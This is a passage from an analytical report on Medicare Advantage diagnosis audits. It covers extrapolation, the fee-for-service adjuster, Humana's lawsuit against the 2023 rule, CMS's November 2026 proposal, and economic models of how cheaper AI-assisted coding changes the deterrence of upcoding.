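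The argument for the lower end is that CMS chooses the sample size and should bear the risk of choosing a small one. The argument for the middle estimate is that the insurer reported the codes and could check its own charts to show that the true figure is lower. Extrapolation itself is better established in law than either choice. The government has used it in traditional Medicare for decades, and several federal appeals courts have upheld it, including in 2020 the Fifth Circuit, where Humana's case is now pending.

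### The fee-for-service adjuster

Insurers' second objection would apply even if CMS read every chart. CMS sets the price of each condition from traditional Medicare claims, and nobody audits the diagnoses on those claims against medical records in the same way. Insurers say that if some of those diagnoses are unsupported, the prices are too low, and an insurer that must justify every code will be underpaid.

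Unsupported diagnosis codes in traditional Medicare lower the amount CMS assigns to a condition. Suppose 1,000 people in traditional Medicare cost $10,000 a year each, and 80 of them have a condition that costs another $5,000. Doctors report the condition for those 80 and for 20 people who don't have it. The 100 people with the code cost $14,000 on average, so CMS's regression prices the code at $4,000 instead of $5,000.

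Suppose a private insurer enrolls 1,000 people just like these, with the same 100 codes. It receives $400,000 for the condition, exactly what the condition costs. If an audit removes the 20 unsupported codes, the insurer keeps $320,000 and is $80,000 short. The fee-for-service adjuster was meant to prevent this shortfall. It would set a tolerated level of error based on the error in traditional Medicare, also called fee-for-service, and CMS would recover only what exceeded that level.

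CMS accepted the idea of an adjuster in 2012. According to Business Law Today, a legal magazine, CMS recognized in its method that year that audits judged diagnoses by medical records while the risk model relied on claims. CMS said it would calculate the size of the adjuster from a later study, but it has never applied one in an audit it has issued.

Whether insurers are underpaid depends on why the codes are unsupported. If the 20 people in the example have the condition and their doctors merely kept poor notes, they cost $15,000 each like the others. The regression then gives the full $5,000, and the price is not too low.

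The objection also leaves out the opposite error, the real conditions that doctors in traditional Medicare don't record. Suppose 100 people have the condition, and doctors record it for 80 of them, miss the other 20, and report it for 20 healthy people as before. The 20 missed cases raise the average cost of people without the code, so the base payment for everybody rises to $10,111 and the price of the code falls to $3,889. An insurer that reports exactly the 100 true cases receives $10.5 million, which is what its members cost, because the higher base payment makes up for the lower price of the code. But an insurer that misses the same 20 people, and loses its 20 unsupported codes in an audit, receives about $78,000 less than its members cost.

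The argument for the adjuster is therefore much stronger for an insurer that codes the way doctors in traditional Medicare do than for one that searches its members' charts for everything the doctors missed.

### The government's answer

In 2018, CMS proposed dropping the adjuster, based on a study it had promised in 2012. CMS had concluded from the study that errors in traditional Medicare claims had no systematic effect on risk scores, and therefore none on payments to insurers. Insurers and other commenters criticized the study at length, and some submitted studies of their own. CMS extended the comment period several times, released its data and reran the study to supply figures it had not kept the first time. In the 2023 final rule, CMS said it still disagreed with its critics, but it no longer relied on the study.

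The remaining dispute was about the purpose of an audit. CMS says that if no medical record supports a diagnosis, the insurer was never entitled to payment for that code and should return all of it. CMS also says it should correct the prices if they are wrong. MedPAC agreed that an adjuster would be the wrong remedy even if the prices contained a systematic error.

CMS also said an adjuster would be unfair because it would compensate only audited insurers, while the others still received the same low prices. That is a good reason when CMS audits only a few contracts, but a weaker one if it audits every contract each year, because every insurer would then get the adjuster.

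Insurers rely on a clause in the Medicare statute that requires CMS to adjust payments to ensure "actuarial equivalence." This means a plan should receive what traditional Medicare would expect to spend on people in the same health. CMS reads the clause as governing only how it designs the payment model, not an insurer's duty to return money it should not have received.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had already read the clause that way in 2021. UnitedHealthcare had challenged a separate rule, which gives an insurer 60 days to refund a payment once it learns that a diagnosis lacks support. The court held that the clause does not limit the duty to refund. It also saw no evidence that traditional Medicare data skewed the prices, and noted that UnitedHealthcare had never challenged the prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022. But the appeals court's ruling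 did not concern RADV, and a court in Texas does not have to follow it.

CMS also argued that it would be odd for the same part of the statute to require the coding adjustment's payment cut and forbid CMS to recover unsupported payments in full. In this account, the adjustment addresses the average coding difference between private plans and traditional Medicare, including differences due to accurate codes, while audits address individual codes that no record supports.

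Audits and the coding adjustment overlap more than CMS suggests, because unsupported codes also raise the average that the adjustment is supposed to offset. If audits recovered all the payments for those codes, a smaller cut would be enough. This overlap is at most a future concern. The excess payments that MedPAC expects to remain in 2026 after the cut are well above CMS's estimate for unsupported codes, which suggests that insurers as a group would still be overpaid if CMS recovered every unsupported dollar.

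Individual insurers might still be paid the wrong amount after both a uniform cut and an audit. After the 5.9 percent cut, an insurer that codes like traditional Medicare receives about 0.94 of the correct amount. If 5 percent of its payment rests on unsupported codes and an audit recovers all of it, the insurer's payment falls to about 0.89 of the correct amount. An insurer that codes 20 percent above traditional Medicare, with the same share of unsupported codes, ends up with about 1.07 times the correct amount. An adjuster, which builds an allowance into the audit, would reduce the first insurer's loss but would also apply to the second, which is still overpaid. Insurers are right that full recovery can underpay some of them, but an allowance in the audit is a poor way to fix this, as CMS argues.

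### The 2023 rule and Humana's lawsuit

CMS's final rule, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage*, appeared in February 2023. It let CMS extrapolate from its samples in audits of payment year 2018 and later, and ruled out an adjuster. For earlier years, CMS would collect only the overpayments it found in the samples.

Humana sued in federal court in northern Texas, arguing that leaving out the adjuster was arbitrary and contrary to the statute, that CMS could not apply the rule to payments made years before the rule existed, and that CMS had not given the public a proper chance to comment. The government first tried to have the case moved or dismissed, and failed.

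On September 25, 2025, the court vacated (canceled) the rule and sent the matter back to CMS. It decided only the claim about public comment. A Medicare rule may not contain a provision that isn't a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal the public saw. Both the proposal and the final rule left out the adjuster, but the court objected that CMS had changed its reasons for doing so. In 2018 CMS argued that an audit was the wrong place to correct payment errors and that an adjuster would treat insurers unequally. In 2023 it argued that, as a matter of law, actuarial equivalence does not apply to audits. The court held that Humana could not reasonably have foreseen that change.

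The government filed its appeal in November 2025. Shumate and colleagues argue that the test applies to a rule's provisions, not to the agency's reasons for them. They also argue that the reasons never changed, because "payment accuracy" in the proposal and "actuarial equivalence" in the final rule are two names for one idea. Their strongest evidence is a June 2019 notice in which CMS asked for comments on whether the section containing the equivalence requirement mandates an adjuster, prohibits one or otherwise bears on the question. An insurer's lawyers would almost certainly have noticed the subject, but the Texas court had read the notice and found it too vague to warn anyone of the argument CMS eventually made.

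Some precedent supports Humana. In 2021 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, wrote that an agency must explain its rationale clearly and open it to public comment. The government replies that the agency in that case had relied on new data it never disclosed, and that nobody accuses CMS of doing so here. But Humana objected that CMS relied on the D.C. court's decision, which came out after the proposal.

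The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. A government win would restore the rule, but the case would continue because the Texas court never decided Humana's claims about the adjuster itself and about applying the rule to past years. If the government loses, CMS could still adopt the same policy again, provided it set out all its reasons in the proposal. No court has yet decided whether CMS may lawfully extrapolate in Medicare Advantage without an adjuster.

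### The proposal of November 2026

In February 2026, CMS's *Request for Information (RFI) Related to Comprehensive Regulations to Uncover Suspicious Healthcare* asked for ideas on fighting fraud across its programs. A proposed rule, called CRUSH, followed on November 16 and includes changes to RADV. CMS estimates that these changes would recover an average of about $9 billion in overpayments per payment year, and it is taking comments until January 19, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026).

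Most of the proposed rule is not about audits. NCPA's summary for pharmacists, *CMS issues proposed rule on program integrity for Medicare, MA, Medicaid, CHIP* (2026), lists new grounds for expelling providers from Medicare, tighter rules for equipment suppliers and a duty for Medicare Advantage insurers to report suspected fraud to CMS. CMS expects the whole rule to save $90 billion over ten years, according to Vaidya's *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (2026). But if that estimate counts savings in the same way as the estimate of $9 billion a year from audits, audits would account for nearly all the savings.

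The estimate of $9 billion a year in collections makes sense only if CMS extrapolates from the enrollees it samples. Medicare pays private plans roughly $17,600 a year per member, so $9 billion is everything it pays for about 500,000 people. To collect that much from sampled enrollees alone, at 200 per contract, CMS would have to sample more than 2,500 contracts and find that every dollar paid for those enrollees was an error. Kronick and colleagues counted 697 contracts in their study of 2021 payments.

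The $9 billion figure also looks high next to CMS's earlier estimate that unsupported diagnoses cost over $10 billion a year. If CMS billed insurers at the lower end of a 90 percent interval, as in the example with 200 charts, it would recover about two-thirds of the overpayment. Collecting $9 billion would then require about $13.5 billion in unsupported payments. The program has grown, so the true total may well be that large. If it isn't, CMS would have to collect close to the middle estimate from each contract, with no allowance for errors in traditional Medicare, an issue Humana took to court.

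## What audits find, deter and cost

Whether CMS can collect $9 billion a year depends on how many of the insurers' codes lack support, and published audits differ widely on that. In July 2026 UnitedHealth reported that an outside review had supported almost 97 percent of the diagnoses from HouseCalls, its home-visit program for members (Parduhn 2026, *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported*). In September the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) published the two audits that together found almost $180 million in overpayments for 2020 and 2021. The Humana plan accounted for $131 million (Chastain 2026, *HHS OIG: HumanaChoice, UnitedHealthcare Overbilled Medicare by $180 Million*) and the UnitedHealthcare plan for at least $46.9 million (Cathell 2026, *Minnesota-based UnitedHealthcare overbilled Medicare by $47 million*).

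### Why one review finds 97 percent and another 9

The September reports belong to a series of audits of "high-risk" diagnoses, and earlier reports in the series found high rates of unsupported diagnoses. At a Humana plan in Louisiana, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* found no support for the diagnoses in 218 of 240 sampled enrollee-years (one person's membership for one year). Becker's *Humana Medicare Advantage plan received $34.4M in overpayments* reports that 207 of 270 were unsupported at another Humana plan, and RISE Health's *OIG audit roundup* reports 254 of 294 at UCare Minnesota. By contrast, when HHS OIG audited all the paying conditions of 200 people in a Humana contract, for payments made in 2015, it found support for 1,322 of 1,525 conditions.

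| Plan or program | What the reviewers sampled | Supported (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth HouseCalls | Diagnoses from home visits | almost 97 |
| Humana, 2015 payments | All paying conditions of 200 people | 87 |
| HumanaChoice | Enrollee-years with a high-risk diagnosis | 23 |
| UCare Minnesota | Enrollee-years with a high-risk diagnosis | 14 |
| Humana Louisiana | Enrollee-years with a high-risk diagnosis | 9 |

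Sampling explains most of the spread. The high-risk list covers ten groups of diagnoses, according to RISE Health: acute stroke, heart attack, embolism, sepsis, pressure ulcers and five cancers. Within each group, the inspector general looks for inconsistent claims, such as an acute stroke on a doctor's claim with no matching hospital stay. Many of the Louisiana errors were old conditions coded as current ones, according to Becker's *Humana received $10.5M in Medicare Advantage overpayments, OIG audit finds*. A patient who had a stroke in 2012 should be coded as having a history of stroke, which pays nothing or much less than an acute stroke.

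The inspector general draws its sample at random from the flagged cases and extrapolates only to them, so its failure rates don't apply to an insurer's other codes. Suppose an insurer reports 1,000 diagnoses, of which 30 are in the flagged group. If 27 of those 30 fail and 3 of the other 970 do, the insurer can truthfully report that 97 percent of its diagnoses are supported, even though an audit of the flagged group would find support for only 10 percent.

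Random samples also find errors that cost the insurer money. The best evidence is CMS's contract audits for 2011 through 2013. InsuranceNewsNet's *Hidden audits reveal millions in overcharges by Medicare Advantage plans*, a reprinted news investigation, covers 90 of these audits, which found $22.5 million in overpayments and $10.5 million in underpayments among the people sampled. Eight audits of UnitedHealthcare plans found that Medicare had paid too much, and seven found that it had paid too little. All 11 audits of Humana plans found overpayment. UnitedHealthcare therefore has some grounds for saying that its codes mostly withstand audit, at least for years before private plans' coding rose as much as it has since.

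The HouseCalls figure also depends on what counts as support for a code, and this is its greatest weakness. The clinician who makes a home visit sees the patient face to face and signs a note. If that note counts as support, as it generally would under CMS's rules, the review mostly tested whether the reported code matched what the visiting clinician wrote. Requiring evidence from the patient's own doctor would be a stricter test.

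The inspector general also found that $7.5 billion in payments for 2023 rested on diagnoses from home assessments and related chart reviews, with no other record of care for those conditions. Thirteen conditions accounted for three-quarters of the money, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Medicare Advantage plans received billions from Medicare for home visits*. The inspector general urged CMS to restrict the use of such diagnoses, and CMS disagreed. The $7.5 billion can include diagnoses that passed the HouseCalls review.

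Who orders the review also matters. UnitedHealth was under pressure over home visits when it reported its result, and it had every reason to choose a test its program would pass. The inspector general targets codes that are likely to contain errors. Both figures may be correct, but neither estimates how many codes in Medicare Advantage are unsupported. The Humana audit of 2015 payments comes closer, though it covers only one contract.

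Even a 3 percent failure rate would lead to large overpayments. In the Louisiana sample, each failed enrollee-year had brought in about $2,500. If members average three paying conditions worth $2,500 each and 3 percent of the conditions fail, the insurer collects $225 too much per member per year. Across 35 million members, that is about $8 billion, not far below CMS's estimate for unsupported diagnoses.

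### Coders disagree, and findings shrink

Auditors treat their own reading of a chart as the correct one, although coders often disagree. In Hsia and colleagues' *Accuracy of Diagnostic Coding for Medicare Patients under the Prospective-Payment System* (1988), reviewers recoded about 7,000 hospital stays and assigned a different DRG to roughly one in five. About 62 percent of the errors had favored the hospital. Honest disagreement should favor the hospital about half the time, so the excess looks like a response to payment, but the other 38 percent of errors had cost the hospital money. In King, Lipsky and Sharp's *Expert Agreement in Current Procedural Terminology Evaluation and Management Coding* (2002), certified coding specialists often chose different levels for the same office visit notes.

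To make false rejections less likely, HHS OIG sends a code that fails to a second coder, and a physician decides if the two disagree. This doesn't help if the insurer has failed to find the right record, which is a common reason for findings to change. After Humana sent more records and objected to the method in the audit of its 2015 payments, HHS OIG cut the refund it was seeking by about a quarter, from $263.1 million to $197.7 million, before any formal appeal had begun.

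Extrapolation multiplies the effect of each correction. If a sample of 200 people represents 50,000, one rejected code worth $2,500 adds $625,000 to the middle estimate of the overpayment. A letter from a cardiologist's office that supports the code can remove that amount.

Auditors have fared worse on appeal in traditional Medicare. In *Improvements Are Needed at the Administrative Law Judge Level of Medicare Appeals* (2012), the inspector general found that judges at the third level of appeal ruled fully for the appellant in 56 percent of appeals and in 72 percent of hospital appeals. In 2014, with hundreds of thousands of cases waiting, CMS offered hospitals 68 percent of the disputed amount if they dropped their appeals over short stays. The offer may have reflected CMS's estimate of its chances of winning, or CMS may just have wanted to clear the backlog.

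These rates overstate how often auditors are wrong, because payees appeal the cases they expect to win. If hospitals appealed a third of all denials and won 72 percent of those appeals, about a quarter of all denials would have been mistaken, which is still a large share. Judges also disagreed with one another, and most of the hospital cases concerned whether a patient had needed admission, which is easier to dispute than whether a chart mentions diabetes.

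### What the hospital audits deterred

Audits recover money, but they may save more by deterring claims that payees would otherwise have submitted. The best evidence comes from *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi 2024), a study of Medicare's recovery audit program. CMS divided the country into four regions, hired a private firm in each to review past hospital claims, and paid it roughly 9 to 12.5 percent of what it recovered. The firms concentrated on short stays because Medicare pays a fixed price for an admission regardless of its length, and a patient who goes home the next day could often have been treated as an outpatient for less.

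Shi compared hospitals on either side of the borders between audit regions, because audited hospitals differ from unaudited ones and a simple comparison would mislead. Hospitals near a border serve similar patients but were overseen by different audit firms, some far more aggressive than others. When audits intensified on one side, admissions fell there relative to the other.

Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on this monitoring. Shi attributes most of the savings to admissions that hospitals no longer made. The fee schedule roughly supports this. Audit firms keep at least 9 percent of the payments they reclaim, so they recover at most about $11 for each dollar of fee. Reclaimed payments therefore account for at most half of the savings, and successful appeals would have lowered that share.

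Shi tested whether audits harmed patients by using a rule that took effect in 2013, under which auditors were to leave alone stays that crossed two midnights. A patient who reaches the emergency room at 1 a.m. has to stay almost a day longer to cross two midnights than one who arrives at 11 p.m. The two are about equally ill on average, but a hospital that admits the later arrival takes a greater risk of an audit. Hospitals admitted fewer of the after-midnight patients, but those patients were no more likely to come back within a month. Shi found no evidence that patients on the margin of admission were worse off.

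Medicare's return on the audits leaves out what hospitals spent to comply. An early draft, Shi's *The Costs and Benefits of Monitoring Providers* (2021), estimated that hospitals spent $173 on compliance for every $1,000 Medicare saved. According to the published version, these costs were mostly upfront and included software for assessing whether care was medically necessary. Based on the draft's figure, the audits were still well worth doing, but hospitals that had admitted patients properly also bore compliance costs.

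### Why a diagnosis audit deters less

The $24 may not carry over to Medicare Advantage. A hospital that lost a short stay on audit had already paid for the nurses and the bed, which gave those audits a deterrent that audits of diagnoses lack. For example, the pneumonia stay without complications in the earlier price table pays $4,574. If it costs the hospital $3,660, the hospital makes $914 when nobody checks and loses $3,660 when an auditor denies the whole claim, so a one-in-five chance of denial is enough to wipe out the expected profit.

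Submitting an unsupported code costs an insurer almost nothing. If an auditor catches it, the insurer returns the money and is back where it started. Unless there is also a penalty, any chance of escaping detection makes the code profitable.

CMS has audited about 30 of roughly 1,000 contracts a year, according to InsuranceNewsNet. At that rate, an insurer can expect to return about three cents of each unsupported dollar, even if CMS extrapolates perfectly. For repayment alone to deter unsupported billing, CMS would have to demand about 33 times the overpayment. CMS now plans to audit every contract every year, which would remove most of this problem and is a much bigger change than the dispute over extrapolation suggests. Insurers could still keep some of the money, because in the example with 200 charts, billing the lower end of the confidence interval recovered about two-thirds of the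 overpayment.

Delay further reduces the value of what the insurer repays. The inspector general published the Louisiana audit of 2017 and 2018 payments in December 2025. At 5 percent interest, a dollar repaid eight years late costs the insurer the equivalent of 68 cents at the time of the original payment, if no interest is charged on the debt. Since the insurer repays two-thirds of each unsupported dollar, it gives back about 45 cents in those terms, even though its contract was certain to be audited.

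The wait continues after an audit is published. WilmerHale's *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* (2025) explains that the inspector general only recommends refunds, while CMS makes the final determination and collects the money. HHS OIG still lists the Louisiana refund as unimplemented, along with the $197.7 million for 2015, which it recommended more than five years ago.

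Limits on extrapolation have reduced the repayments the inspector general requests, which gives insurers little reason to fear its audits. It estimated that the Louisiana plan had been overpaid by at least $10.5 million, but requested $5.5 million because CMS's rules allowed extrapolated recoveries only from 2018. For another Humana plan, Becker's reports that the inspector general estimated $27.3 million in overpayments for 2015 and 2016 and requested $480,295, less than 2 percent of that amount.

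It is unknown whether the audits have changed coding. The September 2026 findings don't prove that Humana and UnitedHealthcare ignored earlier ones, because the codes behind the 2020 and 2021 payments date mostly from 2019 and 2020, before most of the reports in the series had come out. The inspector general's list of suspect diagnoses is now public, and insurers can screen for them cheaply, so errors in those diagnoses will probably fall. That would be little evidence of improvement in codes that aren't on the list.

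### Insiders and treble damages

The False Claims Act supplies the penalty that audits lack. A defendant can owe three times the government's loss, plus a fine for each claim, and a private person who sues on the government's behalf receives 15 to 30 percent of the recovery. With treble damages, a one-in-three chance of being caught is enough to make a false code unprofitable.

Jetson Leder-Luis's *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* is the main study of this deterrent effect. It examines several successful whistleblower suits against health care providers. For each, it compares Medicare spending on the disputed kind of claim with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other spending chosen to follow the same path before the suit. Settlements worth $1.9 billion deterred an estimated $18.9 billion in claims. Like Shi, Leder-Luis finds that deterrence saves more money than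 is recovered.

The ten-to-one ratio probably overstates how well the law works. It comes from successful suits over billing practices large enough to show up in national data, while the typical suit is smaller and often fails. Most of the claims also concerned treatments, so, as with Shi, the result may not carry over to diagnoses.

An auditor can tell that a patient's record doesn't support a code, but the record can't show intent. An employee can provide evidence of intent by testifying, for example, that managers told reviewers to add codes and never delete any.

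Claims over diagnoses alone can lead to large settlements. In August 2026 the company that used to run The Villages Health, a Florida medical group that Humana bought in 2025, settled claims that it had submitted false Medicare Advantage diagnoses from 2020 to 2024. Parduhn (2026), in *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare*, puts the settlement at $542 million, three times what the September audits later found at the Humana and UnitedHealthcare plans together. The company agreed to pay one and a half times the roughly $361 million it had estimated it owed Medicare. It was already bankrupt, according to Rettino (2026) in *The Villages' Medicare Advantage Saga Now Has a $541 Million Bill*, and the government may collect much less.

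Investigations also account for most of the recoveries and savings the inspector general reports. From October 2025 through March 2026, the total was $5.56 billion, according to Becker's *Federal healthcare watchdog reports $5.6B in recoveries, savings* (2026). Investigations, which include fraud cases, produced $4.3 billion of that, and audits and evaluations produced $814 million. The office claims $12.70 for each dollar invested. That is about half of Shi's figure, but the two aren't comparable because the office counts money the government expects to receive and leaves out deterrence.

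### Who gets audited, and who can afford it

A uniform cut takes money from careful payees without checking them. Under an audit, careful payees have nothing to repay, but they still have to produce records, and the amount of work depends very little on their size. A sample of 200 members is a tenth of the membership in a contract with 2,000 members, but only one in 2,500 in a contract with 500,000.

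An audit office with a fixed number of coders has an incentive to focus on large contracts, because it can identify more overpayment for each enrollee-year it reviews. The inspector general sampled 294 enrollee-years at UCare Minnesota and estimated an overpayment of $4.7 million, or about $16,000 per enrollee-year reviewed. At HumanaChoice, it sampled 270 and estimated $34.4 million, or about $127,000 each. Focusing on large contracts is also roughly fair, since the largest insurers received most of the excess payments.

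Selection hasn't followed that logic very strictly. Besides Humana and UnitedHealthcare, HHS OIG's *What's New* (2026) lists diagnosis audits this year of Gateway Health Plan and of Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama, and audits of individual hospitals and home health agencies. In its reply to the Louisiana audit, Humana argued that CMS should audit every plan every year. Humana has an obvious interest in seeing its competitors audited, but the argument is sound, because no plan could complain of being singled out if CMS audited them all.

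Contingency fees distort selection differently, because a firm that keeps a tenth of what it recovers looks for expensive claims that it can deny quickly, whether or not those are the worst errors. Medicare's recovery auditors had to return the fee when a hospital won on appeal, which discouraged reckless denials. Medicare also paid hospitals about 12 cents a page, up to a cap per record, for copies of inpatient records, but that payment did not cover the cost of an appeal.

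Selecting audits by expected error rate can also be unfair when the errors are in the paperwork. Community clinics that treat poor patients tend to write less detailed notes, as the safety-net insurers in ACAP say of their own networks. Their patients' diagnoses will fail audits more often even if the patients are just as ill, so an auditor who follows failure rates will keep returning to those clinics. Researchers have found uneven selection by race in US tax audits, but nobody seems to have published a comparable test for audits of diagnoses.

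Penalties beyond repayment weigh most on small payees. The inspector general barred more than 1,200 people and entities from federal health programs between October 2025 and March 2026, according to Halleman (2026), in *HHS watchdog says it's targeting Medicaid, Medicare Advantage fraud*. Exclusion can put a clinic or supplier out of business, but no regulator could plausibly expel Humana or UnitedHealthcare, which together cover about 15 million older people by Chastain's count.

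The cost of contesting an audit finding doesn't shrink with the sum in dispute. If it takes $50,000 in lawyers, coders and statisticians, a practice told to repay $40,000 will pay even when it is right, while an insurer facing a $131 million repayment will contest every chart. Recoveries from large insurers are low partly because these insurers have enough at stake to justify a defense.

Delay reduces the penalty for an insurer that keeps the money during its appeal, but it can ruin a small provider in traditional Medicare, where CMS may start withholding payments after the second of five levels of appeal. In *Family Rehabilitation v. Azar*, a Texas home health agency faced a demand for more than $7 million, which a contractor had extrapolated from 43 claims. The agency depended almost entirely on Medicare, and the wait for a hearing before a judge was three to five years. It told the courts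 it would go out of business long before then. In 2018 the Fifth Circuit allowed its suit to proceed, and a district judge stopped the withholding until the agency could have its hearing.

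## What cheap reporting does to each response

Whether an unsupported code is worth reporting depends on how much it pays, how much it costs to produce, and how likely the payee is to have to return the money. AI tools mainly lower the cost. A small model can be used to compare how well audits and uniform cuts work as that cost falls.

### The break-even chance

Suppose an unsupported code pays *g* and costs *c* to produce, and the payee has to return the payment with probability *p*. The payee spends *c* either way, so its expected profit is (1 − *p*)*g* − *c*. Gaming is profitable only if *p* is below (*g* − *c*)/*g*.

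Suppose a diagnosis adds $3,000 to an insurer's payment. If a nurse produces it by reading old charts, at a cost of $300, gaming is profitable unless the insurer's chance of having to repay exceeds 90 percent. If software does the same work for $30, the break-even chance rises to 99 percent.

A penalty lowers these figures. If the insurer must repay three times the gain, its expected profit is *g* − 3*pg* − *c*, and the break-even chance is (*g* − *c*)/3*g*. A uniform 10 percent cut has much less effect because it only lowers the price of the code to $2,700.

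| A code that pays $3,000 | Costs $300 to produce | Costs $30 to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even chance of being caught, repayment only | 90 percent | 99 percent |
| Break-even chance, three times the gain repaid | 30 percent | 33 percent |
| Profit after a 10 percent uniform cut, no audit | $2,400 | $2,670 |

As the cost of producing codes falls toward zero, the break-even chance of an audit rises toward 100% with repayment alone, but never exceeds one in three with triple repayment.

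A 10 percent cut discourages an unsupported code as much as a 10 percent chance of having to repay it, since both leave the payee with 90 percent of the price on average. A regulator using only cuts would have to cut the price by 99 percent to make the $30 code unprofitable. A cut also lowers the price of supported codes by the same percentage, while an audit leaves their price unchanged and only requires the payee to produce records.

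Cheap reporting changes more for small codes, because the $3,000 code was already very profitable at the old cost. Nobody would spend $300 to produce a code worth $200, even without audits. At a cost of $30, the same code earns $170, and only an 85 percent chance of repayment would make it unprofitable. For a code worth $400, the break-even chance of repayment rises from 25 percent to 92.5 percent. Cheap reporting therefore makes many codes profitable that auditors never had to check before. A 10 percent payment cut would discourage only the codes worth between $30 and about $33.

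Extrapolation raises *p*. In the earlier example of a contract with 50,000 enrollees, the insurer has a 0.4 percent chance of repaying anything for an unsupported code if CMS collects only for the 200 people it samples. If CMS extrapolates and bills the lower end of the interval, the insurer repays about two-thirds of its gain. Even then, a code that costs $30 to report earns about $960 on average if CMS audits the contract every year. Requiring the insurer to repay one and a half times the billed amount would remove that profit.

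### Doubtful codes

The insurer often doesn't know whether a code will survive an audit. Suppose CMS checks every code and demands repayment, with no penalty, for each one that fails. A code with a chance *s* of surviving earns *sg* − *c* on average. The $3,000 code is then worth submitting if its chance is more than 10 percent at a cost of $300, or more than 1 percent at a cost of $30. At the lower cost, even a complete audit would let the insurer profit from submitting almost any code and leave CMS to find the invalid ones.

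Triple repayment stops this, since a code would need a 67 percent chance of surviving an audit to be worth reporting. But a penalty high enough to deter speculative codes will deter some honest ones too. Triple repayment would discourage an insurer from reporting a real condition that a busy clinic documented badly, for example, if the record had only a 60 percent chance of passing.

### Where the model is too simple

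The model assumes that payees weigh the gain from a false report against the expected penalty, and this assumption has some support. Groß, Jürges and Wiesen (2021) ran a laboratory experiment in which participants reported birth weights, as obstetrics staff do, and earned money according to German hospital prices. Random audits with a low chance of detection reduced false reports only when combined with fines. The model predicts the same result, although laboratory participants, unlike hospital staff, don't risk their jobs or licenses.

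Real doctors seem to be more selective. Jürges and Köberlein found that upcoding in German neonatal units rose with the financial reward and with how sick a baby was for its weight. A doctor who thought only of money would upcode any baby near a payment boundary. The researchers suggest that staff may find it easier to cheat when the higher payment matches what the baby's care will cost. This restraint depends on a person at the bedside making the choice. Nobody knows how much of it would remain if software proposed the code and a clinician only accepted it.

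The triple figure also makes the law look stronger than it is, because treble damages apply only to false claims made knowingly. For most codes, the row with 90 and 99 percent is the right comparison.

### What theory says about audits

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) reaches similar results with a more general model, in which an agency awards a benefit using a score based partly on what people report about themselves. Lying costs nothing, but anyone the agency catches loses the benefit and pays a fine. Without audits, only a scoring rule that ignores the self-reported facts gives nobody a reason to lie. With audits and a fixed number of benefits to give, nobody gains by lying if the chance of an audit times the sum of the benefit and the fine is at least as large as the benefit. The agency must therefore audit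 every recipient if there is no fine, and one in three if the fine is twice the benefit. The break-even figures of 99 and 33 percent are close to these limits because $30 is close to the zero cost of lying assumed in the model.

When everyone above a threshold score gets the benefit, the best policy is to audit all suspicious reports with equal probability. A report is suspicious if the person's true facts might not have qualified. If the agency checked some lies less often than others, people would switch to those. Diagnoses differ in price, so equal probability isn't exactly right for coding audits, but predictable targets are still a problem. For payment year 2020, CMS draws its audit samples only from the quarter of enrollees whose risk scores its models predict will fall most on review, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods And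 Instructions* (2026). For 2018 and 2019 it drew from the top tenth. This targeting finds more errors per chart, but an insurer that works out what the models flag can easily move its doubtful codes to other members.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models an institution that chooses how often to check each kind of claim when faking has a cost. In its example, getting a loan is worth 1 to an applicant, who can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misstate assets at a cost of 0.2. Being caught costs another 2. With a 5 percent chance of detection, lying has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant lies. At 40 percent it costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. The two options cost the same at a 20 percent chance of detection. If software reduced the cost of misstating assets from 0.2 to 0.02, that threshold would rise to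 29 percent, and it would reach only 30 percent if the cost fell to zero. As in the simple model, a real penalty limits the damage cheap reporting can do.

A regulator shouldn't audit as much as it can. Audits sometimes flag honest people, so their benefit to society rises with the intensity of auditing until gaming just stops, and then falls. Audits also cost money, and full deterrence is optimal only if they are free. Payees respond only to the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so a rare, severe penalty deters as well as a frequent, mild one. An institution that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer severe penalties with little checking, but society does better with milder penalties and more checking. Cheaper auditing is valuable partly because it lets a regulator move toward milder penalties.

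A payee that can inflate its coding in several ways is harder to stop. An insurer can add a diagnosis through a home visit, a chart review or a note from an ordinary appointment. If CMS audits only home visits, the insurer can use the other two, so audits work only if they cover all three. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that dividing a fixed inspection budget among overlapping routes is computationally hard in general, but tractable if the regulator can buy more inspection at a constant price.

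*Upcoding and Optimal Auditing in Health Care* (Kuhn and Siciliani, 2008) also considers how price affects care. In its model, a hospital can raise its reported activity by improving quality, which attracts patients, or by upcoding. Quality and upcoding rise and fall together in the cases the paper compares, so a payer that lowers the price to discourage upcoding should expect to lose some quality too, which counts against the uniform cut.

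A payer may be tempted not to commit itself to an audit policy in advance, because audits that deter everyone find nothing and look like a waste. In one version of the model, a payer that cannot make this commitment audits more, buys less quality and ends up worse off. CMS has published a calendar of its audits, which is a form of commitment. But Crowell & Moring report that it hasn't decided whether to extrapolate the 2020 results, and the size of the repayment depends mostly on that decision.

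### Paying less for data that people can manipulate

A regulator can also pay less for each code, and Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much less. Each agent in their model reports a number equal to the agent's true value plus some inflation. The inflation grows with the weight that payment puts on the report, how easy manipulation is in general, and the agent's own skill at gaming. The regulator wants each payment to match the true value as closely as possible.

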